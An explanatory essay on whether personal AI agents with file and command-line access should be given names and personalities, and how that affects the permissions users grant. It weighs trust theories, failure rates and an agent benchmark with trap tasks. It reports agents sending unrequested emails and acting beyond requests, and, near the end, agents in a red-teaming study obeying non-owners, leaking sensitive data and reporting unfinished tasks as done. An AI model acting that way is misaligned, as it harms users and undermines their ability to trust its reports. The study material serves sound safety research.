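# Should personal AI agents with access to files and the command line be presented as characters?

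## Personal agents, their characters and their permissions

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system that carries out tasks for one user over time, using that user's files, accounts or devices. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a web page, sending an email, editing a document or running a command. In 2026 OpenAI and Meta both began offering such agents to the general public. Many agents have a name, a face or a written personality. Many also have system privileges, meaning the ability to read and change files, run commands or act through the user's accounts. Someone setting up an agent may therefore choose its name and decide what it can access in the same sitting. If the first choice influences the second, the user may give the agent more access than its reliability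 justifies, and it could then delete, send or buy things the user didn't want it to.

### From a message to a command

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If a user wants a recording transcribed, a chatbot can recommend a program and explain how to install it, but the user has to install and run it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an email. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to reply, and send it.

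When a user writes to a personal agent, often through an ordinary chat app, the agent software typically places the message inside a longer text called the context, which also holds the developer's instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools. The model processes the context and produces more text, which may include a reply to the user, a request to use a tool, or both. A tool request might be a command for the shell, the interface through which a computer accepts typed commands. The software checks the request against whatever rules are in force. If the rules allow it, the software runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the updated context. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

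Early in 2026, a reporter for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* forwarded some voice memos to an agent. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then installed it, ran it and saved the transcripts to a document on the desktop. The reporter wanted transcripts, and the agent chose to install a new program to produce them.

Shell access differs from older kinds of automation mainly in the range of commands it allows. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa carry out a limited set of commands, so a user can know more or less what they can do. A shell accepts nearly anything the user's account has the right to do, and deleting a folder is no harder than listing its contents. An agent's mistake may already have changed the disk by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

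### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. It became popular at the start of 2026 as Clawdbot and was briefly called Moltbot. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to an existing one, such as Anthropic's Claude, and to chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It runs on the user's own machine, and many people leave it running day and night on a small computer bought for the purpose.

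Because the agent runs locally, it can technically access the files and programs on the machine it runs on from the start. It gains access to email, calendars and other services as the user connects them. According to Scientific American, the agent interrupts its user only for passwords or payment details. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by the magazine, regards broad access as inherent in the design, since an agent that cannot read files, use credentials and execute commands is of little use.

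During set-up, the program prompts the user for a name, a personality (the suggestions include "robot" and "ghost in the machine") and a "vibe" such as warm or chaotic. The reporter chose the name "Cy", the personality "AI assistant" and the vibe "sharp and efficient". A friend's agent was called "Samantha". OpenClaw stores these choices in plain text files that the user can edit. IDENTITY.md holds short facts such as the name, and SOUL.md holds the personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also recommends having opinions, describing an assistant without a personality as "just a search engine with extra steps".

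OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md into the model's context in normal sessions, according to the developers' guide to the file. The guide recommends filling it with tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness, and advises against including a life story or a security policy. Operating rules belong in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The template doesn't quite keep to this division. Alongside its remarks on style, one line urges the agent to be resourceful before asking, and another requires it to check before taking any public or outbound action that nobody requested. Both lines concern when the agent should consult the user, which is a matter of permission.

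### Dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The first users were subscribers to the Pro and Business Premium plans (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the company started narrowly because of the computing power dots use and because it wanted to learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced their arrival in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and their activation by default for Enterprise customers. Users on the Pro and Plus plans must be at least 18.

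The figure on the screen is a small, brightly coloured creature, which OpenAI's artwork shows as a plush toy. The user names it and can change its appearance. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees named his creature Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*.

Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and at first has access to nothing else. Requests for more access appear when a task needs it. Through plugins, a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps once the user has connected them. It can also work on the user's Mac if the user grants access by clicking on the dot character itself. This access covers one Mac at a time and works only while the ChatGPT app is open there. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to be useful, but Riley notes that its connections to the user's apps are then read-only. Since 2 December, dots can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords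 if the user approves.

### Muse

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, in the United States only, for people aged 18 and over. Users write to it through WhatsApp or its own app on iOS or Android. Most uses are free, and heavier users can pay for a subscription. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a software-based computer isolated from others on the same hardware, which also stores the user's data. According to Meta's press release, published on WebWire as *Introducing Muse*, the machine has its own browser and Muse can work across the apps a person uses daily.

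A user gives Muse a goal, and Muse produces a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a second agent, Sentinel, helps keep Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Muse can also reach beyond the cloud; Voorhees mentions that it can join a Tailscale network, which privately links a person's own devices.

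Meta relies much less on personality to present its agent. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a "secure, private personal AI agent". The name "Muse" still suggests a character, though less strongly than "Puck" or "Samantha".

### What makes up a character

Here, an agent has a character when it is presented as a particular individual. A designer can add or remove most parts of a character separately, and each part that can be changed this way is a human-like cue.

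The name is the easiest layer to add. The company can choose it, or the user can, as with dots and OpenClaw. The effect may differ between the two, because users who choose a name have already put some work into the agent. The avatar is the picture, and it doesn't need to look human. A plush creature has few if any human features but is still plainly a character.

Voice and first-person speech form a third layer. Near the end of the reporter's first days with OpenClaw, he or she received a phone call from a slightly robotic male voice that introduced itself as Cy. Users can also hold voice conversations with dots. First-person speech makes characters harder to study, because chatbots with no name or face also say "I". Researchers have to decide whether an agent without a character still counts as plain if it speaks in the first person.

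Unlike a name on a label or a picture, personality text such as the contents of SOUL.md is visible to the user only through its results. The text goes into the model's context, which the model also uses to produce commands, so it can change what the agent does as well as how the agent sounds.

The last layer is the claimed role, such as "assistant", "colleague" or "chief of staff". A role implies a level of competence. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that when Altman introduced dots, he likened delegating to one to delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". People give a chief of staff a good deal of access. But a role can also suggest less access. Scientific American advised its readers to treat OpenClaw like a new hire, with minimum permissions and close supervision until it had earned more. Both comparisons cast the agent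 as a person, but they imply nearly opposite settings. More character therefore need not mean more access, and the effect of character on access, if there is one, may depend partly on which character the agent is given.

### Three ways to let an agent act

Standing permission is access that a user grants once, so that the agent doesn't have to ask again before later actions. Users grant it when they connect a calendar to a dot or let the dot use a Mac. Standing permission can be narrow, as with the read-only connections that dots have when they work unprompted.

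With runtime approval, the user accepts or rejects a single action when the agent proposes it. One early tester of dots had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, drew up the invoice and held it until he approved it. Unlike standing permission, runtime approval lets the user see the specific action before deciding, but the user has to be available and read what the agent proposes.

Under automatic review, a model takes the user's place in approving an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area in which most actions need no approval. When an action would cross the boundary, a separate agent approves or denies it. Users can instead make these decisions themselves or switch to a full-access mode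 with no such checks. In an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, the other 720 would all have gone to the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the rejected actions, and the remaining 3 went to the user.

Dots and Muse combine the three. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can write Custom Rules about what a dot may do alone, and that a separate check runs before certain actions. According to Riley, these are actions that could touch a user's accounts or share information.

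One of these kinds of permission can turn into another. A user who approves a website login is asked about one action, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. That single approval gives the dot standing access to the account, so counting approvals underestimates how much users allow in such cases.

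### Trust, reliance and overreach

Trust is the user's belief that the agent will do what the user wants. Reliance is acting on that belief, such as by delegating a task or accepting advice. A user can easily have one without the other. They may think well of an agent but still keep it away from their tax records, or doubt it but click "approve" because the request is blocking their work. A questionnaire about trust therefore gives only indirect evidence about the permissions users grant.

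Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent sorts mail correctly 99 times in 100 and tidies folders correctly 80 times in 100. A user with calibrated trust expects less of it with folders, and expects more if an update fixes the problem. Meta's stated aim for Muse is similar. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) hopes to give readers a sense of "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice". Trust in an agent with a character can stay calibrated only if the feeling the character produces doesn't outweigh what the user knows about the agent's record.

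An agent overreaches when it does more than the user asked for. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate photographs overreaches if it also deletes the blurred ones, even if the user is pleased with the result. Mistyping a figure in a table is a plain error, because the agent is still working within its task. Some cases are harder to classify. The transcription program that OpenClaw installed was arguably part of the request, because transcribing the memos required some program, but a user who never wants unfamiliar software on their machine would disagree.

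A grant of permission is excessive when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. This doesn't depend on what the agent later does with the permission, so a user may grant too much and see no harm for years.

### The question

With the same agent and the same task, does adding a character change what users allow?

"The same agent" means the same model with the same tools, error rate and rules about when to consult the user. "The same task" means identical work with the same stakes. "What users allow" means which folders and accounts they open, for how long, which proposed actions they approve, and whether they hand approval over to a reviewing model. The cleanest test would randomly assign users to see either the character or a plain version. The effect of the character is then *G*₁ − *G*₀, where *G*₁ is the average access users grant the character and *G*₀ is the average they grant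 the plain version.

Comparing existing products cannot provide this number. Dots and OpenClaw both have names, but Dots starts out confined to a cloud computer, while OpenClaw starts out on the user's own machine. Their users also differ in technical skill and probably in appetite for risk. Comparing OpenClaw users who wrote a rich SOUL.md with users who left the file bare is not enough either, because the first group chose to write one and the text may have changed how their agents behave.

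If users approved more requests from an agent presented as a character, that would not show whether the extra access was excessive. Suppose that eight of ten requests are worth approving and two are harmful, and that users of the plain agent approve six of the good ones and neither of the harmful ones. Users of the character agent approve eight in total. If the two extra approvals are the remaining good requests, the character has corrected an excess of caution. It has done damage if they are the harmful ones. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if it includes requests that users ought to refuse.

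## What theories of trust predict about named agents

Anyone who expects a character to raise *G*₁ above *G*₀ is assuming a causal chain, usually without stating it. A human-like cue, such as the name Puck, leads the user to attribute a mind or a motive to the agent. This makes the user trust the agent more, and so grant it access to a folder or approve a command that they would have refused a plain version of the same software.

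The chain can break at any of these steps. A user may find the plush creature charming without attributing anything to it, or may attribute a motive to it and dislike that motive. A user may also come to trust the agent more without giving it more permission. Psychologists and engineers developed the relevant theories for other purposes, such as office management and the control of factory pumps, and each theory covers only part of the chain.

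### From a cue to a mind

Designers control the cues an agent shows, but not how users interpret them. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (2026) distinguishes human-likeness, which is a property of what the agent shows, from anthropomorphism, which is the perceiver's inference that something nonhuman has human traits, motives or feelings.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three conditions that make people more likely to infer that a nonhuman thing has human traits. The first is that the thing brings knowledge about humans to mind and the knowledge seems to fit. People know themselves far better than they know software, so they reason from that knowledge. Eyes or a voice can be enough to start this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) adds gestures and the sense that a robot belongs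 to one's own group. The second condition is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company.

Of these conditions, only the first depends directly on the character. Loneliness depends on the user, and the wish to predict depends a good deal on how erratic the agent is. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues varied how predictable a nonhuman agent seemed across five studies, and found that people anthropomorphised it more when it seemed less predictable. In some of this work, participants read descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, which describes the gadgets, also reports that people who anthropomorphise a thing then come to see it as more predictable.

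If a personal agent sometimes does exactly what the user asked and sometimes also installs a new program, its user will want an explanation, and "it was trying to help" is an easy one. The agent may then seem more consistent than it is. But users can explain its behavior this way whether or not it has a name, so the difference between *G*₁ and *G*₀ might be small for an erratic agent simply because users of the plain version already see a mind in it.

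In 1996, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply the rules of social life to computers even if they don't believe the software has a mind. Pak (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, notes that people often do this unknowingly. On this view, someone might approve a request from Puck because turning down a polite request feels rude, while reporting no more trust in Puck than in a bare command window. The character would then affect the user's decision directly rather than by raising trust.

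The fit between character and user may also matter more than the amount of character. People tend to like others whose personalities resemble their own, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reports the same pattern for software. Phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" appeals to submissive ones. OpenClaw has an advantage here over companies that give every customer the same character, because its users write the personality and will presumably write one they like.

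### From a mind to trust

The most widely used account of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This is a step closer to action than a mere expectation, though it still isn't action. They derive it from three judgements about the other party, together with the truster's general readiness to trust:

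- Ability is the set of skills that lets the party get something done in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

The definition applies only to a party that the truster sees as acting with volition. By this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Plain software is arguably more like the rain than like a colleague. If a character makes the software seem more like a colleague, the user begins to make a different kind of judgement, one in which goodwill matters.

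Lee and See adapted the scheme to automation. They replaced ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (the use its designers built it for). They acknowledge that the last substitution is strained, because automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. People may still attribute intentions to it, especially when it talks.

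If the agent that tidies folders correctly 80 times in 100 is named Samantha and given a warm voice and a habit of asking how the day went, the user has what looks like evidence that it means well, but no evidence that it can tell a duplicate photograph from a near-duplicate. Mayer and colleagues say that benevolence is not sufficient for trust. In their example, a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability doesn't know whom to tell about what, and damages the career that he or she meant to help. Users of an agent presented as a character may respond to its apparent goodwill and forget to ask whether it can do the task.

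This argument needs two qualifications. First, some characters carry information about how the agent works. If a personality file instructs the agent to check before every deletion, and the model follows the instruction, then a user who sees the agent as cautious is right. Second, a character can change perceived ability without changing real ability. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, cite research in which people expected assistants with human names and manners to perform like competent human aides, and other work in which a friendly, informal style made an adviser look less professional. A chatty agent named Samantha could therefore seem more benevolent but less able, with no net change in trust.

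A claimed role affects perceived ability more directly. Lee and See point out that people often trust by category. Someone will trust an engineer they have never met, for example, because of the education and regulation behind the title. An agent that its maker compares to an engineer benefits from that trust without having passed the examinations. This kind of trust tends to be fragile because it rests on assurances about normal conditions and can collapse in abnormal ones.

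The theories also differ over timing. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, and benevolence to matter more as the parties get to know each other. If that carries over to agents, the effect of a warm character should grow over weeks, and a half-hour experiment would underestimate it. Lee and See found that trust in automation can develop in the opposite order. Operators who received a written description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in its purpose and learned about its dependability later. A set-up screen that introduces a friendly helper is a similar description, so its effect could be largest on the first day, when the user is also deciding what to connect to the agent.

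### From trust to a permission

Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust in the other party with the risk they perceive in the situation, and take the risk only if trust is greater. Let *T* be the user's trust in the plain agent, *D* the trust that a character adds, and *R* the perceived risk of a particular request. The user grants the request to the plain agent when *T* > *R*, and to the character when *T* + *D* > *R*. With *D* positive, the character changes the answer only when

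*T* ≤ *R* < *T* + *D*.

Suppose that *T* is 50 and *D* is 10, and that the user puts the risk of reading a calendar at 20, of sending an email at 55 and of deleting a folder at 90. The user would let the plain agent only read the calendar, would let the character also send the email, and would let neither delete the folder. A character could therefore affect trust and still matter little compared with the nature of the action, and an experiment that offered only harmless or only alarming requests would find no effect on what users allow. These numbers are invented, since nobody has a common scale for trust and risk, and Mayer and colleagues call trust the hardest part of their model to measure.

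Users can also grant an agent more access without trusting it more, if something else lowers the risk. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a manager would punish any betrayal. A sandbox or a reliable undo button similarly lowers *R*, so granting permission requires less trust. Lee and See add that reliance also depends on workload, the effort of switching the automation on, and the user's confidence in doing the job by hand. In the studies they review, operators with low confidence in their own skill were more inclined to leave control to the machine. Someone who has never typed a command can't do the shell agent's work by hand, and may grant it access whatever it is called.

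There is some direct evidence that people's beliefs about an AI affect whether they delegate to it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 people who checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed by task. On each trial, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted independently, and their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be. These beliefs also carried over between tasks, though the tasks had little in common. Someone who finished one task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher. A personal agent uses one name for its work on mail, folders and the shell, which might well encourage this carryover, but the experiment did not test that. Accepting a corrected sentence is also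 a much smaller decision than giving an agent access to a home directory.

Reani and colleagues propose a different version of the chain, in which risk comes after trust. In their model, perceived human-likeness raises both cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on warmth and care, and greater trust then lowers perceived risk. They tested the model on financial advice and measured risk as how risky it would seem to follow the adviser's recommendation. That measure includes the user's opinion of the adviser, which Mayer and colleagues keep out of perceived risk. A lower score on Reani's measure therefore doesn't show that users have misjudged the action. They may know what deleting a folder involves and expect this agent to delete the right one.

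### Guarded users and disappointed ones

So far a character has either raised access or left it alone. There are respectable reasons to expect it to lower access.

When two people deal with each other, each knows that the other is forming an opinion. Lee and See observe that this symmetry is missing between a person and a machine. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Delegation to the supposed human depended on how participants thought others saw them, but delegation to the machine did not. Presenting an agent as a character might restore some of the symmetry, so a user who wouldn't mind a plain indexing program scanning a diary may mind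 an agent named Samantha reading it. The experiment gives a reason to think that a social presence matters, but it doesn't show that it makes people guarded, because participants who thought others found them untrustworthy delegated more to the supposed human.

Users who think an agent has a mind may also suspect it of bad intentions toward them. Reani and colleagues describe a study by Kim and McGill of gambling machines with human eyes. People who felt powerless saw more risk in these machines, while people who felt powerful saw less. If personal agents are similar, the same character could lead users who feel powerful to grant more access and users who feel powerless to grant less. The average of *G*₁ − *G*₀ could then be close to zero even though the character affected both groups.

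A user who expects a chief of staff will be more disappointed by a muddled calendar than a user who expects a script. Lee and See report that people who expect perfect automation may stop using it once they find it imperfect, and that a gap between expectation and behaviour can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. But they also report that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on performance alone, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* mentions earlier work in which human-like agents kept more of their users' trust after an error. Perhaps the effect depends on what the character leads users to expect, in which case a first mistake should do more damage if the agent's job title implies competence than if its personality implies only goodwill. Trust does not usually collapse suddenly, though. The participants of Biswas and colleagues revised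 their beliefs at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

### Shneiderman against Maes, 1997

The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, debated much of this at two conferences in early 1997, before anyone could buy a personal agent. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. Maes defended software agents, which learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else.

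Shneiderman's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users should be responsible for what their computers do.
2. People can take responsibility only for what they control, and they can control only what they can predict.
3. Agents, and human-like agents above all, make computers harder to predict and control.
4. Designers should therefore show users the options and let them act for themselves.

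Maes accepted the first premise. She said people should answer for the agents they delegate to, and she couldn't see why this was a special problem for agents rather than for software in general.

She resisted the second. When she takes her car to a mechanic, she doesn't mind giving up control over the details of the repair, provided the job is done more or less satisfactorily. She also thought people had little choice, because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and busy people have to delegate. She still required that users understand the agent and never feel out of control, so the disagreement was about how much control a responsible person needs. The mechanic is a good but limited example, because an owner soon finds out if the car won't start, whereas a user may not find out for months that an agent deleted the wrong folder.

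A questioner asked both speakers about medical systems and cockpits. Maes answered that she had chosen tasks in which errors would do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Much of her case depends on that restriction, which excludes an agent with shell access. Her closest project to such an agent was Kasbah, a marketplace where agents traded second-hand goods. A user might tell the agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and stop after two months. Because this standing permission had a minimum price and an expiry date, the most the user could lose was a CD sold cheaply.

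On the third premise, Shneiderman charged that human-like interfaces deceive users, make them more anxious, reduce their control and weaken their sense of responsibility. Maes barely disputed this. She said that most agents had no character and that the most successful were nearly invisible. Shneiderman quoted her earlier writing, in which agents would appear on the screen as living entities with animated faces, and welcomed "the new Pattie". She replied that he was quoting separate research on synthetic characters. He conceded "half a point", that software may adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as the driver can still predict what the pedal will do. By the end they disagreed very little about characters, though they still disagreed a good deal about delegation. Citing Maes in favour of giving an agent a face therefore misrepresents her argument.

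Some of Shneiderman's evidence is out of date. He thought that speech would remain a niche tool, but talking assistants are now common. He also pointed to failed products, including Microsoft's Bob. Those failures aren't evidence about excess permission, since a character that nobody wants to use is unlikely to get much access. His claim about responsibility doesn't depend on the market. In his closing remarks, he used it to ask promoters of agents to show users what is happening so that they can supervise. He also asked for tests with real users doing real tasks.

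Shneiderman gave an example in a note beside the printed text. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. During the second debate, a colleague borrowed the camera to photograph the stage, and most of the pictures were out of focus because the camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow central area. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the colleague as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for providing no feedback. The colleague relied too much on the camera even though it had no name or face, which suggests that a plain presentation alone would not have met Shneiderman's worry.

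### Rival predictions

The accounts differ on points that experiments could measure.

| Account | Access granted to the character, compared with the plain version | Result that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived goodwill | Higher | Users rate the character as better-meaning but no more able, and the extra approvals include harmful requests |
| Social rules | Higher | Approvals rise with no rise in reported trust, and the difference shrinks if the plain version also says "I" |
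| Feeling watched | Lower | The drop appears for diaries and private messages but not for impersonal files |
| Disappointed expectations | Higher at first, lower later | After the same error, the character loses more access than the plain version |
| Nature of the action | Almost the same | Perceived risk accounts for most decisions, and character matters only for requests of middling risk |

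## How much access an agent's reliability justifies

Even if presenting an agent as a character leads users to grant it more access, we can call the extra access excessive only by a standard that doesn't depend on what users do.

### Weighing a task against a deleted folder

Let *b* be the expected benefit of letting an agent do a task, *p* the chance that it does serious harm along the way, and *L* the part of the resulting loss that the user cannot undo. The agent's reliability justifies access when

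*b* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose tidying a folder saves the user time worth 2 euros and a bad deletion costs 300 euros. If the agent makes that mistake once in 200 tasks, the expected loss is 1.50 euros per task, so the user should let it tidy, but at once in 50 tasks the expected loss is 6 euros and the user should refuse. If backups recover 90% of what a bad deletion destroys, the permanent loss falls to 30 euros. The expected loss at one mistake in 50 tasks is then 0.60 euros per task, and the user should give even the less reliable agent access.

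The highest failure rate a user should accept is *b*/*L*, which is 1 in 150 without backups and 1 in 15 with them. Backups help as much as making the agent ten times more reliable, and most people can set them up in an afternoon. But they don't help if the agent emails a diary to the wrong person, because they can't undo the disclosure. A user may therefore be justified in giving the same agent access to one folder but not another.

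Standing permission covers many tasks. Over 100 tidying tasks with a failure rate of 1 in 200, the expected benefit is 200 euros and the expected loss is 150, so access is still justified under the formula. But the chance of at least one bad deletion is about 39%. Someone with one laptop and no savings might reasonably refuse that risk, although a company running thousands of agents can plan around the average loss.

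*p* is the difficult quantity because users can hardly learn it from experience. An agent that fails on average once in 50 tasks has about a 36% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 150, a user would need to see about 450 tasks in a row without a bad deletion. Most people will have formed an opinion of the agent long before then, based on something else, perhaps its manner.

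### Competence and alignment

A low failure rate may not be enough to justify access. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call trust in an assistant justified when the user has good evidence of its competence, meaning that it has the skills to do what it is supposed to do, and of its alignment with the user's values and interests. Trust in the developer likewise requires good evidence that it is able to build such an assistant and motivated to build one that serves its users.

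Alignment needs separate attention because a misaligned assistant can complete every task without error. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who regards an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to the user's taste, when its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for preference. If every booking goes through, someone counting failed bookings would put *p* at zero while losing a little money on each trip. The formula can count this as a small loss with a high probability, but only if the user knows about the arrangement, which watching for errors won't reveal.

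Presenting an agent as a character is most likely to mislead users about its alignment. Manzini and colleagues warn that human-like features can make an assistant seem to be on the user's side, but they don't conclude that developers should remove these features. An AI tutor's friendliness might lead a pupil to practise more calculus without misleading the pupil about what the tutor can do or whose interests it serves.

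Their argument is philosophical, and they wrote it before capable assistants of this kind existed. Its most practical point is that when people cannot judge the other party's motives, the relationship should rest on assurances and guarantees that reduce the need for trust. These would come from the assistant's design, the developer's own practices and oversight by third parties. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells assistants, so outside oversight is the part of their proposal that goes most against their employer's interests. A user's own backups are also a guarantee, and they work whatever the developer's motives are.

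### Leniency and poor judgement

Once researchers have a standard for which of an agent's requests users should approve, they can compare it with what users do approve. A character could make users approve more requests of every kind, or it could make them worse at telling a needed action from overreach. The raw approval rate combines these effects. Researchers can measure them separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan.

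Let *H* be the share of needed actions that a user approves and *F* the share of overreaching actions that the user approves. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is about 1.64. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The sensitivity measure *d*′ shows how well the user tells the two kinds of action apart, and it is zero for someone who approves both at the same rate. The criterion *c* measures the user's general tendency to approve or refuse, and it is negative for users who tend to approve. The figures below are invented.

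| Users | Needed actions approved | Overreach approved | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Character that makes users lenient | 98% | 55% | 1.93 | −1.09 |
| Character that clouds their judgement | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The lenient users are readier to approve actions in general, so they approve far more overreach than users of the plain agent, but they are just as good at telling it from needed actions. Users with clouded judgement are about as inclined to approve actions as users of the plain agent, but they block more useful work and let through more harm.

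Clouded judgement is bad at any stakes, but whether leniency helps or harms depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests to tidy a folder, 5 of which would lead to a bad deletion. Compared with users of the plain agent, the lenient users approve about 30 more useful requests, worth 60 euros in total, and on average 0.75 more bad deletions. Those deletions cost 225 euros without backups and 22.50 euros with them, so the lenient users are better off only if they have backups.

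The theory also yields the best criterion for a given set of stakes:

*c*\* = ln[*pL* / ((1 − *p*)*b*)] / *d*′.

With *d*′ at 1.9 and 1 harmful request in 200, the optimal criterion, *c*\*, is about −0.15 without backups and −1.36 with them. Users of the plain agent, whose criterion is −0.70, are too lenient without backups and too strict with them. Reporting only that a character moved the criterion therefore doesn't show whether the move helped.

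These calculations assume that the user's impressions of needed and overreaching actions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also require someone to decide beforehand which actions are overreach, and that isn't always clear.

### Failure rates of existing agents

In September 2026, Wajo AI compared Fo, the personal assistant it built, with OpenClaw. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol et al., 2026) describes a simulated world with a user who answers the agent's questions, people who answer emails, and invented businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines. The agents made three attempts at each of 104 errands, which tested whether they could finish a job, and 60 traps, which tested whether they would do something the user hadn't agreed to.

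In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft but hasn't approved sending it. The agent should ask before it emails Dana. Each trap had matched controls in which acting was right, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The team also ran three language models with the same tools as Fo and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs with no violation | Controls passed |
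|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Three models with a basic instruction | 50–64% | 59–75% | 94–95% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

Fo did better than OpenClaw on the traps, but not by holding back more in general, since both went ahead on the controls about as often. Fo's guardrails are checks that run before an action takes effect. In the transcripts, the model inside Fo still wrote many of the same unrequested emails when the guardrails were on, but a guardrail held each email until the user answered. So a good part of an agent's reliability comes from the software around the model.

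Wajo designed and ran the tasks and sells the agent that did best, which is a reason for caution about the size of the gap. OpenClaw also had fewer tools, with no list for keeping track of open tasks, for example, so some of its failures are weak evidence about its judgement. The simulated user got 11% of its decisions wrong, and the team excluded the runs in which these errors changed a grade.

OpenClaw did something wrong in 26% of trap runs, but every trap contains a temptation, so this also isn't its everyday failure rate. If one ordinary task in 50 contained a temptation, OpenClaw would do something wrong about once in 190 tasks and Fo about once in 860. The 1 in 50 is a guess, because nobody has measured how common such temptations are for real users. The traps concerned emails, private details, spending and unsupported claims, so they don't show how often either agent would wrongly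 delete a folder.

The completion figures also matter for access, since an abandoned errand brings no benefit. If the tidying task is worth 2 euros, its expected benefit would be 0.84 euros at a 42% success rate and 1.42 euros at 71%. Both are below the expected loss of 1.50 euros at 1 bad deletion in 200, so an agent that is harmless most of the time may still not be useful enough to justify the risk.

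Less controlled observations of OpenClaw point to similar problems. Olieslagers and colleagues cite a live red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which researchers deliberately tried to make agents misbehave. OpenClaw agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as done when they weren't. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

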